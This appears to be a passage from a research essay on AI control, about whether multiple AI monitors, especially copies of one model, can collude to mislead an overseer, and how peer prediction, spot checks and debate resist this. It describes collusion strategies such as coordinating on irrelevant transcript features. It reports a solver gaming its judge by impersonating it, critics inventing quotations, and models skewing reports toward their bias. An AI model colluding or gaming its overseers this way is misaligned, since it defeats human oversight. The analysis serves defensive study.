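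Training against a copy thus taught the networks a joint strategy, which they partly kept when they later learned separately. If a company starts from one jointly trained model and fine-tunes each monitor separately, the monitors might also keep such a strategy, although nobody has shown this for language models reporting to an overseer.

### What each kind of monitor needs in order to coordinate

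Exact copies can coordinate their reports without communicating or knowing about each other, because they have the same weights. This works only if their prompts don't lead them to different answers.

Whether separately trained models with similar goals must coordinate to mislead the overseer depends on her rule. Suppose their biases are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.13. If she takes the median score, each can report its own ideal without knowing the others' biases, and she ends up with θ + 0.10. If she shuts the agent down whenever the scores differ, those same reports trigger a shutdown (at θ = 0.50, they would be 0.58, 0.60 and 0.63). To lie successfully, the monitors must all report the same false number, which takes an exchange of messages, past experience with each other, or an obvious choice that occurs to all of them. The most obvious number is usually the truth, so requiring exact agreement gives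 some protection against separate models that it doesn't give against copies.

Agents that interact repeatedly can learn to collude without exchanging messages. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, which involves communication or agreements, from tacit collusion, in which the parties observe and match each other's moves. It describes simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms that interacted repeatedly learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Monitors that score a transcript once and never see each other's scores have no opportunity to learn collusion this way.

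Models might also overestimate how alike they are. Kundu and colleagues showed five models from four developers each other's answers and reasoning on four sets of questions, and the models rated their similarity between 62% and 99%. The ratings stayed high even on a difficult exam where the models' answers differed widely. Two of the five, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also cooperated when given high similarity scores that were supposedly based on random coin tosses or die rolls. Monitors that wrongly take each other for near-copies could attempt a joint lie that fails because they don't share weights.

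A monitor's label doesn't show whether it is a copy of another monitor. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can fork or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost, so two monitors with different names may be near-copies. To find out, the overseer would have to know how their developers made them.

Monitors with opposite goals have the hardest time coordinating. If A's preferred score is 0.1 above the truth (b = 0.1) and B's is 0.1 below it (b = −0.1), any false score that helps one hurts the other. They can still trade across transcripts. Suppose the overseer accepts any score on which both agree, and A weights the first of two transcripts four times as heavily as the second, while B does the reverse. With truthful reports, each loses 4 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.05. If they add 0.1 to the first score and subtract 0.1 from the second, each gets its preferred score on the transcript it weights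 more and loses 0.04 on the other, so both do slightly better. But for this deal to work, each must know the other's weights, agree on the terms, and expect the other to keep to them. If both monitors weight the transcripts equally, the same trade doubles their losses.

### The debate over collusion

Researchers have long disagreed about whether AI systems with different goals would manage to collude against the people who use them to check each other. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that they need not, even if they are far more capable than people. He repeated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), where he lists conditions that affect collusion. It is easier when the systems are few and similar, communicate freely, act repeatedly, and can succeed without all of them taking part. The opposite conditions make it harder, and Drexler thinks developers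 have ordinary engineering reasons to build systems that meet them, since varied proposals and independent critics also improve the answers.

A, B and C meet some of these conditions. They don't talk to each other, and each makes a single decision. But they are few and identical, and under a majority rule two of them are enough to mislead the overseer. Drexler's case for using AI systems to check each other depends on the systems being diverse, so it doesn't support using copies of one model as monitors.

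Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* takes the opposite view, that playing different AIs off against each other stops working once they can reason about each other's code, and that a group of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent". In his example, one AI secretly wants to make staples and designs nanotechnology, while another secretly wants to make paperclips and checks the designs. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve a design it should have rejected.

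A deal to collude depends on verification, because the checker has no reason to rely on a promise it can't verify. Yudkowsky says that agents of human-level intelligence couldn't make such a deal. Both views could be right, since Drexler claims only that people can build systems in which collusion fails, while Yudkowsky is describing minds that can read each other well enough to defeat those systems.

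*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that poor reasoners each have their own biases and that reasoners think more alike as they improve. If so, AI systems will become less diverse as they become more capable. One reply is that AIs seeking power for themselves are also in conflict with each other, and that partly aligned AIs would probably form their own coalition. Both arguments are speculation about systems that did not exist at the time.

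Much of this dispute doesn't apply to copies. A copy doesn't have to verify what another copy will do, and the two have no conflicting goals to compromise on. Companies also mostly deploy copies. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* argues this against Drexler's picture of many specialised services, noting that all copies of ChatGPT are identical.

### Does variation between runs make copies independent?

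Real copies don't always give identical answers, because language models normally pick each token at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

In practice, a model often gives different responses to the same input, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. The lab's researchers sent the same request 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different responses, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. The responses were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

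Identical inputs can produce different answers because of how servers do arithmetic. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the calculations. Willison (2025) quotes the laboratory's conclusion that nearly all services give varying answers mainly because their load, and therefore their batch size, keeps changing. The effect is largest for models that reason at length, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because small early rounding differences can lead to different chains of thought.

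Eighty different texts aren't necessarily 80 different verdicts, since many may reach the same conclusion in different words. Even if the scores do vary, whether this helps the overseer depends on what varies.

If the copies' reports vary randomly around θ + 0.1, where θ is the true value, averaging more of them only gives a more precise estimate of θ + 0.1. With a standard deviation of 0.06 per report, the average of three reports has a standard deviation of about 0.035, and the average of 100 has 0.006, but both averages are still centered 0.1 too high. The random variation comes from other users' traffic, which is unrelated to what the monitor was trained to prefer, so it doesn't give the copies separate motives.

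Operators can also switch off the variation between copies. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode for running models that makes their output reproducible, with an average slowdown of about 34%. It works even above temperature 0 if each request comes with a fixed seed, a number that determines the random choices. An overseer who ran three copies in this mode with the same seed would get the same report three times, with the model's bias unchanged.

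Variation is more useful if it affects whether a copy lies at all. A model that is nearly undecided between reporting a danger and hiding it might do either, depending on how its reasoning develops. If it hides the danger on 20% of runs, independently each time, at least two of three copies hide it only about 10% of the time, so the majority is more reliable than a single run. If it hides the danger on 60% of runs, the majority hides it about 65% of the time, and adding more copies makes the majority even less reliable.

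Even then, the overseer can use disagreements to decide where to look. If the model hides a danger on 95% of runs, three copies will disagree about 14% of the time, but 30 copies will disagree about 79% of the time. One alarm among 29 reassurances is weak evidence of danger, because an honest model may also give inconsistent reports on an ambiguous transcript, but it is still a good reason for her to read the transcript herself. If the model hides the danger on every run, its copies will never disagree, however many she runs.

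## Paying monitors for agreement, for passing spot checks and for exposing errors

Comparing reports can't expose a lie that every copy tells, so the overseer may do better by changing the monitors' rewards. Whoever trains a monitor can base its reward on what other monitors report, on the truth in cases someone has checked, or on whether an opponent refutes the report.

### Why agreement is a poor thing to pay for

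Suppose 10% of transcripts are unsafe. Monitors A and B read the same transcripts, judge every one correctly and report either "safe" or "unsafe". The overseer doesn't know which transcripts are unsafe, so she gives each monitor one point whenever the two reports match. Truthful monitors always match, but so do monitors that call everything safe and monitors that both swap the labels.

A more refined scheme pays for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one monitor's reports reveal about the other's. If two monitors always match, and a share p of their reports say "unsafe", the mutual information is

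−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Truthful monitors have p = 0.1 and earn 0.469 bits per transcript. Always giving the same report, the laziest strategy, earns 0 because it reveals nothing. Monitors that swap the labels have p = 0.9 and also earn 0.469 bits.

Now suppose both monitors say "unsafe" whenever the transcript has an even number of characters. About half of all transcripts do, so p = 0.5 and the monitors earn a full bit.

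| What both monitors report | Points for matching | Bits of mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 0.469 |
| The truth with the labels swapped | 1 | 0.469 |
| Always "safe" | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the character count is even | 1 | 1 |

Reporting the character count earns more than twice as much as reporting the truth, even though the count has nothing to do with risk. With ten possible scores, reporting the last digit of the count would earn about 3.32 bits. Mistakes by the monitors widen the gap, because risk is harder to judge than length. If each monitor misjudges 10% of transcripts, independently of the other, truthful reports earn only 0.09 bits.

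Identical inputs cause this problem. Monitors that saw different parts of the evidence would share little except the state itself, so they could match each other only by reporting something related to it. A and B both see the whole file, so they can coordinate on any feature of it, such as its length, first command or time stamps. Separate models would still have to settle on the same feature, but copies of one model would tend to pick the same one without communicating.

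Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove a general version of this result. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort, or glance at its length and formatting, which take no effort to observe and look the same to every grader. Gao and colleagues consider payment schemes that use only the agents' reports, work for any group of three or more, and don't require the designer to know how the agents' signals are distributed. For every such scheme, there are settings where at least one agent would be paid more in another equilibrium than in the truthful one. If careful reading takes effort, there are also settings where every agent does better when they all report the feature that takes no effort to observe.

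In the proof, the scheme receives only reports, so it can't distinguish a report based on careful reading from one based on a glance. If the grades and the feature visible at a glance happen to follow the same distribution, reporting either earns the same payment, but reporting the feature takes less effort. Gao and colleagues add that agents can create a suitable feature by hashing a description of the object, which means running the text through a function that turns it into an apparently random number. Monitors with the same transcript could do this too.

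### Peer prediction between language models

Peer prediction methods reward an agent according to how well its report predicts other agents' reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts these methods to language models.

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. One participant acts as the source and another as the target. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer from the question alone.
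3. The expert reads the source's answer and estimates the probability again.
4. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
5. The algorithm repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and adds up each source's earnings.

For example, if the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 0.1 to 0.4, the source earns log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The method doesn't use the correct answer at any step.

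Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how the answers are distributed, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payment. In the proof, the source's expected payment for each target is the mutual information between their two answers. Altering an honest answer can discard information but can't add any, so it never raises this payment.

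The theorem doesn't contradict the table above, because it covers only lies that follow a rule for converting a participant's honest answer, its one piece of private information, into a different answer. Reporting the character count isn't such a lie, since two equally dangerous transcripts can have different counts. Swapping the labels is, and it earns exactly as much as the truth once the experts have learned to expect the swap.

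A second theorem lets beliefs differ, provided that the participants and experts are drawn independently from one population and that there are enough of them. Its formula requires about 1,300 participants and as many experts to ensure with 95% probability that no one gains more than 0.1 by deviating. That figure is for yes-or-no answers, with both of the theorem's limits on the variation in beliefs set to 1. Copies of one model are a single draw repeated, so running 1,300 of them wouldn't meet the independence condition.

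The experiments used far smaller groups and still gave good results. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs, using peer prediction scores from an expert with only 135 million parameters. This training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

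They also tested whether the scores could distinguish an honest instance of a model from one told to deceive. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size, whereas peer prediction worked well even when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself and has to rely on the source, so a misleading source does more damage to the expert's prediction and gets a lower score.

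The pattern isn't smooth, though. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest instance of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model higher on 80% of questions. A Mistral model judging instances of itself did so on 53%, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert judging the 7-billion-parameter version did so on only 44%. The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 across mathematical topics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Risk in a transcript is partly a matter of judgement, so the mathematical result may be a poor guide to it.

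The test most relevant to copies varied the number of deceivers among four participants. With a Mistral expert, a single deceiver earned less than the honest participants, but deceivers earned more when there were two or three. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still earned more when there were two deceivers, and results were mixed with three. If copies lie, however, all four lie, so there is no honest answer to make a lie look unpredictable. Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems cover only unilateral deception.

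We can work out what the algorithm would pay exact copies. Once the expert is given the source's report, it predicts the target's with near certainty, so the source earns the negative logarithm of the probability the expert first gave the target's report. If the expert first gives "unsafe" a probability of 10%, each "unsafe" earns 3.32 bits and each "safe" earns 0.15, whether or not the report is true. Copies would therefore earn most by calling everything unsafe. An expert that learned from past reports would soon predict this, and the payment would fall to zero. The copies would then earn most by flagging half the transcripts, chosen by any rule.

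### A payment that can't tell a label from its opposite

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different formula to pay several models that judge whether another model's answers are correct. For each pair of judges, the scheme splits the questions into two batches and counts how often each combination of verdicts occurs in each batch. It then computes a determinant for each batch, which is the number of joint "yes" verdicts times the number of joint "no" verdicts, minus the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. The pair's payment is the product of the two determinants.

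Suppose A and B review two batches of ten transcripts, each with one unsafe transcript. If both are truthful, each determinant is 9 × 1 = 9, and the payment is their product, 81. If both always say "safe", the payment is 0. If both instead report whether each transcript has a feature that five in each batch share, each determinant is 5 × 5 = 25 and the payment is 625. If A alone swaps its labels, it contradicts B on every transcript but loses nothing, because each determinant is −9 and the payment is still 81.

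Chen and colleagues prove that truthful reporting maximizes a judge's expected payment whatever the other judges do, but a judge who consistently swaps the answer labels can expect the same payment. An overseer who knows the correct answers for a few transcripts can easily detect whether a monitor has done this.

The shared feature is harder to deal with. The proof excludes it by assuming that the judges' signals are independent once the true answer is fixed. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that the models run separately. But two monitors that run separately on the same file can still respond to the same irrelevant detail, and copies are especially likely to.

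In their experiments, three judges with about 7 billion parameters each, built on different base models, adjusted their verdicts over ten rounds to raise their payments. The majority verdict was correct on 87.0% of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, the figures were 70.7% and 60.0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, they were 22.5% and 18.1%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. These gains show that the scheme helped weak models pool their knowledge. No judge in these tests had a reason to mislead anyone, so the results don't show whether the scheme would stop a dishonest monitor.

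### Checking a share of the reports

Spot checks avoid the problem of shared features by comparing reports with the truth instead of with each other. Suppose that a monitor gains g from a lie that nobody catches. If the overseer catches it, the monitor forfeits g and also loses L. If she checks a random share q of reports, the expected value of lying is

(1 − q)g − qL.

Truthful reporting brings neither the gain nor the loss, so the monitor does at least as well by telling the truth if

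q ≥ g/(g + L).

The overseer has to check 10% of reports if the penalty is 9 times the gain, but only 1% if the penalty is 99 times the gain.

The number of monitors doesn't appear in this formula, so a lie told by three copies together is as easy to catch as a lie told by one. Identical inputs also reduce the work of checking, because one careful reading of a transcript tests every monitor that reported on it.

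Real checks are less reliable than this. If the person who rereads a transcript notices only half of the lies, the required share doubles, from 10% to 20% in the first example. False accusations also raise the required share, because they make honesty less rewarding. If the reader catches 80% of lies but wrongly accuses honest monitors in 10% of checks, the share is about 14%.

How much work spot checks take depends on the material. At a 10% checking rate, someone would have to establish the truth about 130 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, many of which are millions of tokens long. The formula also requires an estimate of g, which may be small for most transcripts and very large for a few. If hiding one transcript is worth 50 to a monitor and the largest possible penalty is 9, the overseer would have to check such transcripts 85% of the time. The monitor must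 also be unable to guess which reports she will check, or it could lie only about the others.

Gao and colleagues show that checking some reports and paying for agreement on the rest can backfire. They compare this with a simpler scheme that pays a flat amount for every unchecked report. Under natural conditions, every peer prediction scheme they examined needs at least as many checks to make truthful reporting the best-paid equilibrium as the flat scheme needs to make it the best choice whatever the others do.

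For example, suppose that careful reading costs a monitor 0.05, and that a careful report earns 0.5 more than a careless one when the overseer checks it. With flat pay, checking 10% of reports is enough to offset the cost of careful reading, because 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Now suppose the overseer also pays 0.2 for matching another monitor on unchecked transcripts, while all the other monitors report an irrelevant feature that half the transcripts have. A monitor that switches to truthful reports will match the others only half the time, so it loses an average of 0.1 per unchecked transcript. The overseer then has to check 25% of reports to make the switch worthwhile. Paying for agreement discourages monitors from departing from what the group reports, whether or not the group is truthful.

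### What spot checks did for pollution auditors

A field experiment with human auditors shows that changes of this kind can work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire and pay private auditors, who reported the plants' emissions to the regulator. The auditors depended on the plants they judged, much like an AI monitor whose reward includes developers' approval. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment in which they worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 plants.

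At these plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements, whereas plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

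Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules reduced such false reports by 80%. The improvement also appeared when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditors' work under both sets of rules, so it didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

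In terms of the formula, random assignment and central pay reduced the gain from lying, the repeated readings supplied the checks, and accuracy pay increased the loss from getting caught. The experiment introduced these changes together, so it can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that checks alone would have been weak, since plants would still have preferred auditors with a reputation for leniency. Developers could likewise prefer lenient monitors if they chose the monitors for their own agents. Each plant had a single auditor, so none of the improvement came from comparing several auditors' reports. The colleges could measure emissions with instruments, an advantage that may not carry over to AI monitors because no instrument measures the risk in a transcript.

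### Rewarding monitors for defeating each other

Debate requires only a judge who can tell which side has the better argument, whereas spot checks require someone who can establish the truth about at least some transcripts. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the proposal as two AI agents arguing for opposing answers while a human judge decides which is more compelling. If both agents argue optimally, a judge limited to fairly quick computations could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes many problems thought to be far too hard for such a judge alone.

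Shared evidence helps the overseer when monitors are rewarded for exposing each other's errors. Suppose A gives a risk score of 0.2 to the transcript in which the agent copied the access keys, and B earns a reward if it convinces the overseer that A is wrong. B has read the same transcript, so it can point to the command that copied the keys, and the overseer has to read only that passage. A could not support its low score by citing a single passage in the same way. Opposed biases also kept senders honest in some of the cheap talk models. In debate, the reward creates the opposition, so the overseer doesn't have to find monitors whose biases are already opposed.

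The best evidence on training with such a reward comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained one Gemini model as both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic of the solutions. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. For comparison, they also trained a solver with the same judge but no critic.

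Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. It did this occasionally at first, but in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the solver didn't do this, and its accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap without using those answers.

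Critics can fool the judge too. In early tests without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will lead to this unless something restrains the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented it, but they also leave the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

### The judge has to be able to follow the dispute

Suppose that the judge sides with the truth with probability w, that winning is worth 1, and that a successful lie brings an additional gain g. Truth then earns w on average and a lie earns (1 − w)(1 + g), so truth pays at least as well if

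g ≤ (2w − 1)/(1 − w).

A judge who is right 90% of the time can deter lies worth up to 8 times as much as winning the debate. At 58% accuracy, the limit is only about 0.38 times the value of a win, and at 50%, debate provides no incentive to be truthful.

Human judges were close to the lower end of this range in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, although the researchers had made the task hard by ensuring that about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Exchanges with a single AI adviser, which defended one answer, didn't help, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

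AI judges gave mixed results. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, which might be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Adding judges improved accuracy when the judges were people but not when they were copies of one model. When Carro and colleagues combined human verdicts and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 instances were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Discussion after a debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% among seven varied AI judges, while among seven instances of the same model accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%. An overseer who uses copies as judges therefore faces the same weakness as when she uses copies as monitors.

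Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what distinguishes cases where debate works from cases where it doesn't. In their tests on programming and logic puzzles, a strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They tried five pairs of models and scored the judges on how well they recognized both right and wrong answers. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs, compared with hearing only the proposer, and had no clear effect in the other two.

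In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. For one judge, the share of correct verdicts that involved real checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. The judge mostly summarized what the critic had said.

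In their preliminary tests on the programming tasks, adding a second adviser who also argued only for its own answer didn't bring results up to the level of debate. Almost all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added little. At least on tasks like these, one monitor that looks for errors in another's report seems more useful than several that argue on the same side.

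Kenton and colleagues found that rebuttals helped more when the judge was very weak. They stopped their judge from reasoning before it answered and limited it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to bluff by inventing quotations, which the judge often believed. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge.

### When copies argue against each other

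Copies could still cooperate in a debate if they want the same verdict. Suppose that A and B are copies that both prefer lenient treatment of the agent, and that each plays the critic half the time. If the critic always concedes, each copy wins whenever it wrote the report and loses whenever it is the critic, so it wins half its debates, as it would on average in an evenly matched contest. Cooperating therefore doesn't change their average reward, and their shared bias can lead them to let false reassurances stand.

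Training can break this arrangement if it rewards each role separately. In Kenton and colleagues' method, part of the training holds a solution fixed, samples several critiques of it, and reinforces those that do best with the judge. A critic that concedes does worse than one that attacks the same solution, so the model learns to attack even though the solver shares its weights. Critics conceded often at the start of training and rarely by the end. They became equally combative whether instructed to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution.

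The reward could also override instructions to deceive. A solver told to give wrong answers did so at first, but training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. Critics told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors, although the solver's accuracy still improved. Kenton and colleagues tested only deception prompted by instructions, not a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training, which is how a monitor would most likely acquire a lasting bias.

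## How AI models report when honesty costs them something

Crawford and Sobel's model predicts that a biased monitor will tell the overseer only which interval the risk lies in. When researchers gave language models the same incentives, most instead reported the true number plus their bias, which is simpler and more useful to the overseer.

### Language models as biased advisors

The benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues put a language model in the sender's place. Each prompt gave the model the true state to six decimal places, its bias b and its payoff rule. The model then had to write one short message to a receiver who would choose an action after reading it. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. Some prompts were neutral, some included an instruction to the model to maximize its own payoff, and some stressed the importance of accurate and honest communication.

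Eight models produced 39,569 answers. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The others were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. All eight are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the results may not hold for the monitors companies deploy now.

With no bias, every model reported the state exactly. With b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of the state plus b. At the larger biases, a line fitted to the reports still had a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about b, so a model with b = 0.12 that saw 0.50 would typically report 0.62. In the most informative equilibrium, it would reveal only that the state is above 0.26.

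The table compares how much the messages revealed about the state with how much they would reveal in that equilibrium. The measure is mutual information, scaled from 0, when the messages carry no information about the state, to 1, when they identify which of 20 equal bins the state falls in.

| Bias b | Language models | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
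| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The models revealed less as their bias grew, as the theory predicts, but at a bias of b = 0.12 they still revealed about 4.5 times as much as the equilibrium allows. Stressing honesty rather than payoffs in the prompt made almost no difference. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its answers.

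An overseer who knows the bias can subtract it from each score and recover θ almost exactly. At these biases, even an overseer who doesn't know the bias and takes every score at face value does better than in equilibrium. But her restrictions are consistently too tight, and she can't tell this from the scores. If she had two monitors with different biases, their scores would differ by a steady amount. She could learn from this how far apart the biases are, but not which monitor is closer to the truth. To find that out, she needs some transcripts whose risk she already knows.

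The benchmark did not test lenient biases, or any bias as large as monitor A's −0.3. With a bias like that, taking scores at face value would hurt the person relying on them much more.

### Did the models have any reason to be vague?

The receiver in this benchmark was a statistical procedure that learned from the logged messages what each message meant on average. Against such a receiver, the sender's average loss is b² plus the receiver's squared error, whatever code the sender uses, so the sender does best by revealing everything. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do if being vague reduced the sender's loss.

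The prompt didn't tell the models this about the receiver, however, only that someone would read the message and then act. A model that expected the receiver to correct for its bias should have exaggerated further. The models added b once, which is the best report only if the receiver takes it literally. Either they didn't account for how the receiver would respond, or they assumed the receiver would believe the report.

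Another objection is that the benchmark measures obedience. A model told that its payoff is highest when the receiver picks θ + 0.12 may treat θ + 0.12 as the answer it was asked to give. The tiny effect of the honesty wording fits this explanation, since a model weighing honesty against gain should have responded to a reminder about honesty. So the benchmark is better evidence of how models act on a stated goal than of how they act on one acquired in training.

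The reasoning models could report in intervals when prompted. In a further test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told each model how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries lie. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20–64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

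The successful models may not have worked out the boundaries from the incentives, because the formula (each interval is 4b longer than the last) is standard and was probably in their training data. As a check, the researchers told the models to use two more intervals than can exist at that bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash instead stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9–35% of its messages, which suggests that it sometimes did the calculation. No other model stated such an interval in more than 2% of its messages. GPT-5.5 mostly gave bare labels such as "Interval 9", so it may produce a partition for whatever number of intervals it is given.

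Those labels also caused a measurement error, because the researchers' original software took the first number in each message as the report and so read "Interval 7" as 7. At b = 0.01 it counted two intervals in GPT-5.5's answers, although 80% of them gave the correct seven-interval partition. The researchers then also scored the message text directly, without a statistical model.

An overseer therefore can't assume monitors are incapable of strategic vagueness. The reasoning models also understood the conflict of interest. When asked outside the game what each side would want, they answered correctly for both sides in 41 of 45 cases.

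### What agents learn from playing the game

The eight language models had not trained on this game. Training a monitor on how developers respond to its verdicts is closer to the setup in a second group of studies, where a sender starts with no language and learns which messages earn rewards.

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, trained a sender and a receiver together. The state took one of six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The sender kept a running estimate of the reward from each message in each state, and the receiver kept a running estimate of the reward from each action after each message. Both usually chose the option with the highest estimate and occasionally tried another, less often as training went on. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5.

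Most runs ended at or very near an equilibrium. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the sender reported only which interval the true value fell in, and its messages were as informative as in the best or second-best equilibrium. For biases above 0.3, the only equilibrium is babbling, where messages carry no information. So Crawford and Sobel's intervals can emerge from trial and error, without either side reasoning about the other.

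With states 0.2 apart, exact truth is an equilibrium for any bias up to 0.1, but the learners were fully truthful only when the bias was close to zero. By a bias of about 0.05, they were already using the coarser language that is optimal just above 0.1. Asking a biased monitor about clearly separated facts, which in theory keeps it truthful, may therefore work less well if trial and error has shaped its reports.

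In one variation, low states were more common than high ones, just as low-risk transcripts are presumably more common than high-risk ones. The receiver then got a lower payoff than if it had ignored the sender, and the sender gained. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation for this, but suspect it arose because the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions.

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) use a sender that learns in much the same way, but their receiver always responds as well as possible to the sender's current strategy. A sender with no bias learns to report almost truthfully. In simulations with 21 states, the messages it learned to send gave the receiver at least 98% of the benefit of full information, even when it started out sending uninformative ones. No run reached full revelation. The sender occasionally sends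 a random message while it experiments, so the receiver responds cautiously to every message. The sender learns to exaggerate to compensate, and the most extreme states end up sharing messages.

With a bias, the sender never settles down. Calvano and colleagues prove that learning can't converge on any equilibrium of the game once the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states shared one or more messages, and below them the language kept changing in a regular cycle:

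1. The sender wants a higher action than the truth would bring, so in each state it learns to use a message that has so far meant a somewhat higher state.
2. The receiver notices and lowers its response to that message.
3. The sender moves up to a higher message again.
4. This leaves the lowest message almost unused. The receiver now treats it as no news and responds with a middling action.
5. States near the middle find that response attractive and adopt the message, and the climb starts again.

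The receiver could still infer a lot from the messages because it knew what they currently meant, and both sides did better than in Crawford and Sobel's best equilibrium. An overseer of trained monitors would rarely be so well informed. If she had learned what the scores from last month's monitor meant, she might misread this month's. Calvano and colleagues expect that a receiver who adapts more slowly than the sender would get less information, and that communication might even collapse into babbling, but they have not tested this.

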